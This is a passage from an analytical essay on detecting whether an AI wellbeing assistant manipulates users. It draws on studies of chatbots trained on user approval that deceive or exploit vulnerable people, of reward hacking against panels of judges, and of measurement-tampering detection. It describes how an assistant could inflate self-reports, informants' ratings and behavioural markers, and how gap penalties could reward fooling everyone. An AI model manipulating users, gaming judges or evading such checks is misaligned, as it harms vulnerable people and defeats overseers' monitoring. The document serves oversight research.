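The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before they reached training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking people out of them. When the tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the chatbot remarked that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring. In the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to encourage bad habits. The blog summary suggests that the chatbot extrapolated, because training keeps pushing it toward indulgence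 if the slightly more indulgent of two harmless replies always gets the higher rating.

### Vulnerable users and newer models

Later studies have tested whether newer models treat vulnerable people differently. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal, which was always to promote the option the model would otherwise have advised against. An airline's assistant, for example, had to promote a $150 voucher to a customer who was entitled to a $420 refund. Each customer message had two versions that differed by one sentence, in which the customer said, for example, that money was either extremely tight or not an issue.

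Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the goal. Across the nine open models, when the goal was stated plainly, money trouble raised the rate of such replies by 10.4 percentage points more than the matched sentence did, and distress raised it by 6.7 points more. Two newer OpenAI models showed no significant targeting, and one of them, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 per cent of replies. Models can therefore avoid targeting, at least when it comes from an instruction.

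These models were following an operator's orders, so the study doesn't show that training on user approval produces the same behaviour in them. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* doesn't show this either. It ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots and found more concerning behaviour towards vulnerable users than towards controls. However, both studies show that many chatbots react to signs of vulnerability, the ability that targeted manipulation needs.

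### What a gap alarm would have seen

Suppose a new version of Ruth's assistant inflates the life-satisfaction ratings of 2 per cent of users by one standard deviation. The average gap then moves by 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 standard deviations. Under the assumptions of the threshold example, the company would need roughly 27,000 users with informants on each version to detect that change. If only three users in ten have an informant, it would have to assign about 90,000 users to each version.

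A popular app has that many users, but the result would be hard to interpret because a difference of 0.02 could come from a slight real improvement that informants haven't noticed yet.

The change might be somewhat larger if the manipulation also damaged people's lives. Mateo's wife would probably rate his life lower after a few weeks of the chatbot's advice. If informants' ratings of the manipulated users fell by half a standard deviation, the average gap would change by 0.03, and the company would need about 12,000 users per version.

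The company could instead look for signs that a few users have changed a lot. It could measure the upper tail (the share of users whose gap widens past a threshold), the spread of the changes, or the average gap within a group that it defined as vulnerable before the release. The table gives the approximate number of users with informants needed per version for the same 80 per cent chance of detection and 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The vulnerable group is assumed to be a tenth of all users and to include every gameable one.

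| What the company compares | One rating before, one after | Four before, four after |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 27,000 | 7,000 |
| Share past a threshold that 5% of unaffected users pass | 25,000 | 4,000 |
| Share past a threshold that 1% of unaffected users pass | 30,000 | 2,200 |
| Spread of the changes | 41,000 | 3,100 |
| Average gap in the vulnerable group (group members only) | 300 | 100 |

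With single ratings, comparing tails is hardly better than comparing averages, because noise pushes far more people past the threshold than manipulation does. Among 10,000 users, the 5 per cent threshold would flag 490 unaffected users and only 66 of the 200 with inflated ratings. With four weekly ratings before and after, the 1 per cent threshold would flag 98 unaffected users and 106 with inflated ratings, if the errors are independent. Comparing tails then takes less than a third as many users as comparing averages.

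Those false alarms are a minor problem when the company is only comparing two versions, because the old version shows how many to expect by chance. But if the company follows up each alarm individually, it will contact about one unaffected person for every manipulated one.

The spread of the gaps between self-reported and measured wellbeing is a poorer signal. With single ratings, the standard deviation would rise only from 0.83 to 0.85. Faulty trackers and a few extreme answers can also change it, and it doesn't show whether the gaps widened or narrowed.

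Watching a vulnerable group is far more efficient if the company picks the right one. In the table, a fifth of the group's members have inflated self-reports, so the group's average gap moves by 0.2. If the group contained only half of the gameable users, the company would need more than 1,000 members per version instead of 300. If it contained none, the comparison would miss the manipulation.

Checking many groups produces more false alarms, just as checking every week does. With ten independent groups, lowering the false-alarm rate of each test from 5 to 0.5 per cent keeps the chance of at least one false alarm near 5 per cent, but raises the number of users needed in the ideal group from about 300 to about 500.

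A company could sensibly start by monitoring people who have told the assistant about distress or debt, given what Jiang and colleagues found. But it wouldn't think to monitor people who like red. To find unexpected cues like this, it could send the assistant identical messages with different user notes, as the researchers did with Mateo, and see which details change the reply.

In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, Carroll (2024) suggests that a model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal why certain users are gameable, which could help identify more groups to watch. This reasoning is weak evidence, though, because in the trained models it mostly consisted of excuses for whatever training had rewarded. For example, one model reasoned that validating a user's drug habit was its duty as a therapist.

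### Users with no informant

These comparisons all leave out people who have nobody to rate them, and lonely people are more likely to have nobody. Suppose 30 per cent of all users have an informant, but only 10 per cent of gameable users do. Gameable users then make up about 0.7 per cent of the people the company can check, instead of 2 per cent. The average gap moves by 0.007, and detecting that takes about 245,000 users with informants per version, nine times as many as before.

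Manipulation could make this worse. Social isolation was one of the twelve problems in the therapy setting, and a chatbot that encourages someone to avoid other people may also cut them off from the person who would have noticed that something was wrong.

Transcripts are available for everyone, but they may be least reliable for the same vulnerable users. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise replies that exploit a customer's situation. On the open models, the classifiers missed 15.0 to 28.6 per cent of such replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8.1 to 15.8 per cent in the matched conversations, possibly because sympathy and pressure use many of the same words. When a model exploited the fact that a customer had no one to talk to, its most common tactic was to offer itself as someone to rely on, which can easily be mistaken for kindness.

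The company should report how many people in each group have an outside measure of wellbeing, and treat the rest as unchecked. It could also invite a random sample of users without informants to talk to an independent interviewer. The interviewer would still rely heavily on what users said, but would at least hear about missed rent or a lost job.

### How far the simulation carries over

The gameable users gave high ratings for harmful approval because the researchers instructed the model playing them to do so. The booking tool always failed, and risky choices in the advice setting always turned out pleasantly. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for most people, but argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users behave this way. That is a good answer to the objection that few people are so easily led, but it leaves open how consistently those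 few would reward manipulation and how clearly an assistant could recognise them.

Simulated users also converse differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic towards chatbots than real users were. When they became more sycophantic, the chatbot held back its own sycophancy, whereas real users and chatbots reinforced each other's. A simulation can therefore exaggerate how readily users give approval and miss how flattery builds up between a person and a chatbot.

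Williams and colleagues avoided training on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people judging their answers. That study supports the general mechanism, though the judges weren't users with personal troubles and the models had no notes about the judges.

The main model was small even by 2024 standards, and training on longer conversations (up to ten turns) was too unstable to show whether slower manipulation would appear. The training also rewarded approval of individual replies. Mateo might enjoy hearing that his anger is a strength but still report two months later that his life is getting worse.

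An assistant rewarded for weekly life-satisfaction ratings would get one score for dozens of replies, so it would be harder for it to learn which replies worked on which users. A large user base would partly offset this. There seems to be no published experiment that trains a chatbot on such ratings and checks whether it manipulates only a minority of users.

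## Whether an optimizer could move every measure together

An optimizer is a training process, or the system it produces, that searches for whatever raises a given score. In the cases discussed so far, the score came from users, and other evidence could contradict it. But some of the same tricks might also improve informants' ratings and sleep records, and a company might be tempted to reward the assistant for improving those measures too. If every measure rose together, there would be no divergence to signal manipulation.

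### Error that all the measures share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much a panel of imperfect judges can reveal about its own mistakes. Their judges are language models that score a chatbot's replies, but the mathematics also applies to measures of wellbeing. Suppose a company has five measures for Ruth: her own rating, ratings by her sister and a colleague, her sleep, and her time with other people. On a common scale:

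each measure = W + fixed offset + error

W is her true wellbeing, as before, and the offset is any steady rater bias. It doesn't affect changes, so we can leave it out:

average of the measures = W + average error

one measure − average of the measures = its own error − average error

W and any error that all five measures share cancel out of the second line, as they do in the gap, so disagreement between the measures reflects only the errors that differ.

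Let J be the number of measures and ρ the average correlation between their errors, and let each error have a variance of 1. Disagreement here means the average squared distance between a measure and the average of them all. Then:

variance of the average error = [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)(1 − ρ) / J

These two quantities always add up to 1, so when measures of a given accuracy agree more closely, more error remains in their average. The table shows this for five measures.

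| Correlation between errors | Expected disagreement | Error variance left in the average | Effective number of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how many measures with independent errors would give an equally accurate average:

effective number = J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, five measures count as about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. When Afrin and Shihab tested panels of four real language-model judges, each panel counted as about 1.5 independent judges.

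Measures of wellbeing may start out better than that. The earlier estimate of the correlation between mothers' and fathers' errors was about 0.2, and at that level five measures are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. But nobody was trying to influence those parents. Training that rewards all five measures favours whatever raises all five, so it would tend to increase the correlation between their errors.

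### Why the scores alone can't settle it

Suppose each of Ruth's measures rises by one point. Her wellbeing may have risen by a point while the errors stayed the same. Or her wellbeing may not have changed, and every error may have risen by a point:

(W + 1) + error = W + (error + 1)

The two sides are equal for every measure, so anything the company calculates from the measures, whether an average, a gap or a correlation, is the same in both cases. This remains true if the amount differs by user or week, so collecting more data doesn't help. Afrin and Shihab conclude that nobody can identify a shared error from the scores without an outside anchor or some further assumption.

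One such assumption is that real improvement has a recognisable pattern. In the hypothetical example from the first section, an improvement of one standard deviation in wellbeing raised life satisfaction by 0.7 standard deviations and sleep by 0.2. An assistant that raised both by 0.7 would look suspicious, and an optimizer could produce that pattern if the company rewarded it only for the total. But real improvements also vary. Treatment for insomnia may improve sleep most, while a new baby can make someone happier but worsen their sleep. The company could investigate an unusual pattern, but it couldn't expect every real improvement to follow the same one.

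An anchor is a measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the other measures. Subtracting a single imperfect anchor from every measure also subtracts its noise from each one, and that noise then looks exactly like a shared error. If the true variance of the average error is 0.6 and the anchor's noise has a variance of 0.3, the company will estimate 0.9.

Using two anchors with independent errors solves this. The company subtracts each anchor from the average separately and calculates the covariance of the two differences. Each anchor's noise appears in only one difference, so it drops out of the covariance, leaving 0.6.

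Two such anchors are hard to find for anything as open-ended as wellbeing. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges from different model families out of their panels and compared them. The judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics but at −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two interviewers who rely on Ruth's account would have the opposite problem, because they would agree even when her account was wrong.

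### Why more searching makes it worse

Suppose the company builds K versions of the assistant and releases the one with the highest average score. A version's error on each measure is the amount by which it raises that measure beyond what its effect on wellbeing would justify. Some versions will have larger errors than others, and choosing the highest score favours them. Afrin and Shihab show that, apart from any fixed offset, the expected overstatement for the chosen version is at most:

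√(2 × v × ln K)

Here v is the variance of the average error across versions, and the formula assumes that very large errors are rare. The limits below are for five measures, in standard deviations of a single measure's error.

| Versions tried | Independent errors (v = 0.2) | Errors correlate at 0.5 (v = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 3.3 |

These are upper limits, so the usual overstatement will be smaller, but the limit keeps rising slowly as the search goes on. Averaging several measures lowers the limit only by reducing v, and it can't remove the part of v that the measures share.

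Choosing the highest score also favours versions that really help people. Suppose the versions' true benefits have a standard deviation of 0.3, and that benefits and errors follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Then about 31 per cent of the chosen version's apparent advantage is real if the measures' errors are independent of one another, and 13 per cent if they correlate at 0.5. The share is small because the versions' true benefits vary much less than their errors. It would be higher if an assistant could make a large difference to people's lives.

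Under these assumptions, a longer search still produces some real benefit. But training is a search that adjusts to earlier scores, and the formula applies to such a search only if the errors stay as well behaved as they were at the start. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail when a model and its scores change together.

### Training against several judges at once

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring. Much of the research on it concerns reward models, which developers train on people's choices between replies and then use to score a chatbot. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble of five reward models was harder to exploit than one. In some ensembles, the five models shared their initial training on general text and differed only in the final stage, while in others each model had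 its own initial training.

The ensembles did help. In one test, a system wrote many summaries of a Reddit post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble selected the best. A larger model then compared the selected summary with an ordinary one from the same system. It rated the selected summary better 85.3 per cent of the time for a single reward model, 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared initial training, and 90 per cent for ensembles with separate initial training. Measures that differ from the start therefore seem to be more useful, which is also why Ruth's colleague was a better second informant than her mother.

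But some habits earned higher scores from every reward model in an ensemble. About 8 per cent of the replies in the human preference data were lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a chatbot towards replies unlike any in the reward models' training data, where all five models make the same error.

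A recent theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains both results. It concerns a chatbot trained as well as possible against the average score of n reward models drawn independently from the same source, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. If the reward models' errors average out to zero, the chatbot's true performance approaches what training on the true reward would have achieved as n grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models. If the errors share a bias, the chatbot instead approaches one trained on that bias.

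The errors must average to zero for every reply the chatbot could give, which is a much stronger condition than being right on average. Ruth's friends and relatives might be unbiased about her ordinary weeks and still all be too optimistic about a week when the assistant coached her on how to sound. An optimizer would favor replies that produce such weeks. The theorem also assumes independent draws, but a user's informants often know one another.

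Newer experiments have used language models as judges and mathematics problems as the task, so that researchers can check the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a small model according to how confidently a judge answered yes to "Is the answer correct?" When the model served as its own judge, its accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, as the model began to fill its solutions with empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

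Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the model itself and three others from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still eventually collapsed because the model found stock phrases that most of the judges accepted. A company that stopped monitoring after the early success would have concluded that four judges were enough.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used a stricter rule that counted an answer as good only if all three judges accepted it. After training, all three accepted 73 per cent of the model's wrong answers, up from 41 per cent, but the model was no more accurate. A fourth, larger judge that Zhou had kept out of the training accepted 85 per cent of wrong answers, up from 56 per cent.

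That result matters for the gap because the model had learned to make its errors more convincing in general, including to a judge that had played no part in its reward. When Zhou trained the model on its own verdicts alone, judges from two other developers also came to accept more of its wrong answers. One judge's acceptance rate rose from 48 to 57 per cent and the other's from 76 to 92. Similarly, an assistant that the company rewards only for Ruth's ratings might learn habits that raise her sister's ratings too.

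These experiments don't show that training always ends like this. Zhou deliberately prevented the main model from reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20 per cent and left many wrong answers to disguise. When the model could reason and was right about 84 per cent of the time, the judges' approval exceeded its accuracy by only 9 percentage points. By the same logic, an assistant that helps most of its users has less room to inflate their scores. In a repeat with a different model, only three of five training runs showed any inflation, so one run without inflation is weak evidence that the next will have none.

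Better judges also help. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models against judges of several sizes and found that, within a family of judges, the models learned to fool the larger ones less. A mid-sized judge accepted 57 per cent of the smaller model's answers before training and 91 per cent after, while the model's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a judge more than twice that size, acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 per cent and accuracy stayed at 33 per cent. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for true answers, its accuracy improved by about 5 points, so it could learn more than it had learned from training against the judges.

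We know about all these failures only because mathematics problems have known answers. If a company saw its users' ratings, their informants' ratings and a transcript grader's marks all rise, it would have no known answer to check them against.

### Detecting tampering when every measure looks good

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the problem with a puzzle. Cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI system can predict what they will show. The diamond's owner wants to know whether the system is predicting that the diamond will stay in the vault, or that someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to be there.

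*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test with four collections of examples, each with several measurements of some outcome. In one, short programs add objects to a simulated vault or remove them, and three checks test for a diamond by its shine, hardness and printed description. A program might take the diamond, leave a hard rock in its place and rewrite the other two checks. All three checks would then pass even though the diamond was gone. The other collections involve stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor, edited texts, and programs that can pass their tests and still be wrong.

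A detector has to tell these fakes from cases where the outcome is real, even though every measurement is positive in both. It can train on easy examples that contain no tampering and on harder ones that aren't labeled as real or fake. The method that did best on most of the collections used contradictions between measurements. If one check detects a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a detector to tell these contradictory cases from the easy ones, using the internal activity of a model that predicts the measurements. They then applied the detector to cases where all the measurements agreed.

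The method did better than simple alternatives on the stories and the edited texts, but worse on the faulty programs. On those three collections, no method did nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers. Several methods did well on the diamond programs, but the paper's text and results table are inconsistent about how close they came to the trained detector's performance.

The team's summary, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, explains why contradictions between measurements should help expose clumsy tampering. If someone hacks only one of two cameras, for example, the footage won't match. An assistant learning to raise Ruth's ratings would probably also be clumsy at first. Its early versions might raise her rating without raising her sister's, and the company could study those conversations to learn what to look for later.

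But according to the same summary, training favours behaviour that leaves no such evidence, so contradictory examples may become rare just when the company needs them. The company should therefore save the early versions and their data. It should also be cautious about applying these results to a trained assistant, because Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their examples instead of training a system that discovered it.

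Few researchers have used the benchmark since. A reviewer who later posted under the summary counted two citations and questioned the basic premise that people can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. Wellbeing is a good example of something they can't measure this way.

Researchers have also looked for unusual activity inside a model without using contradictory measurements. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in the question and to follow a faulty rule when others did. They tested whether detectors could distinguish the two behaviours from a model's internal activity. Given one example of each, the best detector ranked the pair correctly 94 per cent of the time on average for one model and 79 per cent for another, where guessing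 would give 50 per cent. No detector worked on every model and task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, an earlier progress report on this research, called the drop in performance on the second model discouraging.

Such detectors might help a company decide which conversations to read, but they're too unreliable to replace an outside measure.

### How an assistant could reach the informants

Much of what Ruth's sister knows about her comes from Ruth. If Ruth believes her life has improved, she will sound happier on the phone, and her sister will probably rate her wellbeing higher, even if the assistant doesn't know the sister exists.

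Suppose that when the assistant inflates a user's self-rating, the informant's rating rises by half as much. Inflating the self-rating by 0.2 standard deviations then widens the gap between the two by only 0.1. In the earlier example, the company needed about 273 users with informants on each version to detect a change of 0.2, and it would need about 1,090 to detect 0.1. If the informant's rating rose by the full amount, the gap would not change, and no number of users would be enough to detect the inflation from it.

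An assistant could also influence what Ruth tells her sister, for example by suggesting that she share one good thing about her day. The sister may enjoy hearing it, but she will also hear less about the bad nights. An optimizer rewarded for both women's ratings could learn to give this advice without anyone planning to mislead the sister.

Ruth's sister may use the same assistant. If it tells both of them that most people Ruth's age sleep badly, both may lower their standards. The sister may also ask it whether she should worry about Ruth, and get the same reassurance Ruth got. If 40 per cent of informants use the assistant and their ratings rise as much as the users' do, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.12, and the company needs about 760 users per version.

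The company can easily look for this problem by asking informants which assistants they use. If the gap is wider when the informant doesn't use the company's assistant, shared influence is one possible reason. Another is that people who avoid chatbots may also distrust them and give lower ratings for that reason.

### How it could reach behaviour

An assistant that talks to Ruth every evening can influence what she does, so it could also change behavioural markers such as how long she sleeps, even though she can't sleep longer just by feeling optimistic about it.

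| Measure | What the assistant could do | When the user would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep | End conversations earlier | If she goes to sleep instead of opening another app |
| Steps | Suggest a walk | If she moves too little or enjoys walking |
| Calls to friends | Suggest short, frequent calls | If both people want to talk |
| Smiles at the phone | Open with a joke | For a moment |
| Stress score on a watch | Suggest slow breathing while the watch is taking readings | If she stays calmer afterwards |
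| Transcript grade | Add cautious phrases | If the advice itself becomes more careful |

A weak marker of wellbeing is hard to interpret and also easy to move, because a small change could match the effect of a large real improvement. If sleep correlates with wellbeing at only 0.2, an improvement in wellbeing of one standard deviation would lengthen sleep by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of users' average sleep is an hour, that is twelve minutes. An assistant that got people to bed twelve minutes earlier would then produce the sleep data the company expects from a large improvement in wellbeing.

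A marker can also lose its meaning when someone starts to promote it. People who call their friends often may be happier because they have friends whose company they enjoy. If an assistant prompts a lonely person to call an acquaintance every day, the number of calls rises, but the two may not be friends.

Transcript grades are probably the easiest to move, because the assistant writes half of each transcript. If the company used the grades as a reward, it would be training the assistant against a language-model judge, as Zhou and Wang did.

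### When prompting is help

A good friend might make most of these suggestions. If the assistant suggests that Ruth call her sister, and the two start having dinner on Thursdays again, it has moved a marker by improving her life. There is no manipulation to detect, and the company should be pleased.

Now suppose the assistant suggests a two-minute call every evening because the company's measure counts days with a call. Ruth and her sister soon have little to say, and they stop arranging longer visits. The measure has improved while the relationship has got worse, but nobody has lied and Ruth agreed to every call, so the problem is more a poor target than manipulation. It becomes manipulation if the assistant persuades Ruth to call by misleading her, for instance by telling her that her sister feels neglected when it has no reason to think so.

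Because this can happen without anyone intending it, asking about intent is less useful than asking whether the assistant would give the same advice if nobody recorded the result. A company can test this by telling the assistant that step counting is switched off for a random half of willing users, while still recording their steps with their knowledge. If the assistant suggests fewer walks to that half, it has been suggesting walks partly to raise the step count.

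Passing this test doesn't prove that the advice is good. Training might have made the assistant recommend walking to everyone, whether or not it knows about the tracker. The company would still have to check outcomes that walking doesn't automatically improve, such as whether the person is in less pain or has given up something they liked to fit the walks in.

Ruth's own view matters too. If someone explained that the company measures her calls and asked whether she still wanted the reminders, she might happily say yes. Advice that works only while users don't know the reason for it is much closer to manipulation. However, her agreement would also be a self-report, and the assistant may have shaped it.

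Using many different measures might not force an optimizer to be helpful. A person trying to deceive their doctor might find it harder to fake good sleep, friendships, work and the opinions of several people than to improve their life. An assistant has an easier task, because it needs only a small average rise in each measure and can find the easiest way to produce each one. The case for using many measures is strongest when they track outcomes that are good in themselves, such as being free of debt, because "faking" those would mostly mean achieving them.

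### Comparing the defences

No single defence deals with every route.

| Defence | What it makes harder | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out measures | Training directly on the measure | Tricks that carry over from the rewarded measures |
| Rotation | Learning the peculiarities of one measure | Errors that all the measures share |
| Delayed outcomes | Brief lifts in mood and well-timed questions | Lowered standards that last |
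| Raters with no contact with the assistant | Direct influence on the rater | Whatever the user tells them |

Held-out measures are the minimum safeguard, and they should rely on a different kind of evidence from the measures used in training. Zhou's fourth judge was held out, but the trained model still fooled it because that judge had much the same weakness as the other three. Similarly, an informant who knows how Ruth feels only from what she says is a poor check on her self-report.

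A company can also make a held-out measure unreliable without training on it, by using it to choose which version to release. Suppose it tests 20 versions, each on 273 users with informants, and all 20 really widen the gap by 0.2. By chance, the best-looking version will seem to widen it by only about 0.11. The company should test that version again on new users before believing the lower figure.

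**Rotation** means changing the questions regularly, as with the rotating audit questions in schools. The company could ask informants about Ruth's friendships in one quarter and her work in the next, and retire any question it has used to choose between versions of the assistant. It would need to ask the old and new questions together for a few weeks, so that it didn't mistake the effect of a new question for a change in the gap. There are only so many good questions, though, and an assistant that makes Ruth sound generally cheerful would raise the scores on all of them.

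Unpredictable checks can be powerful when the checker knows the correct answers. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer for a random 10 per cent of the problems, and accuracy no longer collapsed. With only 1 per cent, it fell slightly. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness, so that empty assurances are no longer consistently rewarded. A wellbeing company doesn't have correct answers for even 1 per cent of its users. The closest substitute might be to study a small random sample of users in much more depth, with their consent, through long interviews, several informants and records such as rent payments.

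A flattering conversation can't easily change delayed outcomes. Whether Ruth still has her job and sees her sister six months later depends on much more than how she felt on a Sunday. Because many things besides the assistant affect these outcomes, the company would need many users and randomly assigned versions to isolate the assistant's effect. It would also have to wait for the results. If it released a new version every few months, it would learn that a version had done harm only after replacing it.

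Raters who have no contact with the assistant, such as the independent interviewer suggested earlier, avoid the problem of shared advice, but they still depend on what Ruth tells them.

Another of Zhou's findings suggests how to conduct the interview. One judge accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers even when Zhou told it to work out the problem again and reject anything doubtful. It accepted only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was shown. An interviewer could similarly ask Ruth about concrete events first, such as when she last saw a friend or missed a payment, and record a rating before asking how she thinks her life is going.

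This worked for Zhou because the judge could solve the problems on its own. In a harder test, a small judge that usually got the answer wrong did slightly worse when it had to commit to an answer first. An interviewer who knows almost nothing about Ruth's life would be in the same position as that small judge. Ruth may also describe even concrete events the way the assistant has taught her to see them.

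The most useful combination would include at least one measure that doesn't depend on anyone's account of how Ruth feels, and at least one that the company looks at too late to use in choosing any version. Including these makes it less likely that every measure has the same error, but can't rule it out.

### Why the company shouldn't reward a small gap

Once a company has a good check, it may want to build the check into training. It could reward the assistant for raising Ruth's rating and penalise it for any gap between her rating and her sister's. Suppose the penalty is two points for each point of gap:

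reward = rise in Ruth's rating − 2 × size of the gap

| What the assistant does | Rise in Ruth's rating | Rise in her sister's rating | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates Ruth's rating | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Helps with a problem her sister can see | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Helps with a private worry | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Inflates both ratings | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The penalty stops the assistant from inflating Ruth's rating alone. But it punishes the assistant for helping with a worry that Ruth keeps to herself, and it gives the highest reward for misleading both women. A larger penalty wouldn't change that, because the gap is zero when both ratings are inflated. If the company skipped the penalty for users without an informant, the assistant would also gain from driving informants away.

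A small gap stops being evidence of honesty if the company searches the versions with small gaps for the one with the highest ratings. Suppose there are 100 possible versions of the assistant, of which 30 are honest, 60 inflate only the users' ratings and 10 inflate every measure. Only the honest versions and the 10 that inflate every measure have small gaps, so if the company picks a version at random and finds a small gap, there is a 75 per cent chance that the version is honest. If it instead searches those 40 for the one with the highest ratings, it will probably choose one of the 10 that inflate every measure, even though the gap is just as small.

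Training against a detector removes only the behaviour it can detect, as Williams and colleagues found when they filtered their booking chatbot's training data.

A company can still respond to a gap by withdrawing a version and repairing it, as long as it checks the new version with a measure it did not use for the repair.
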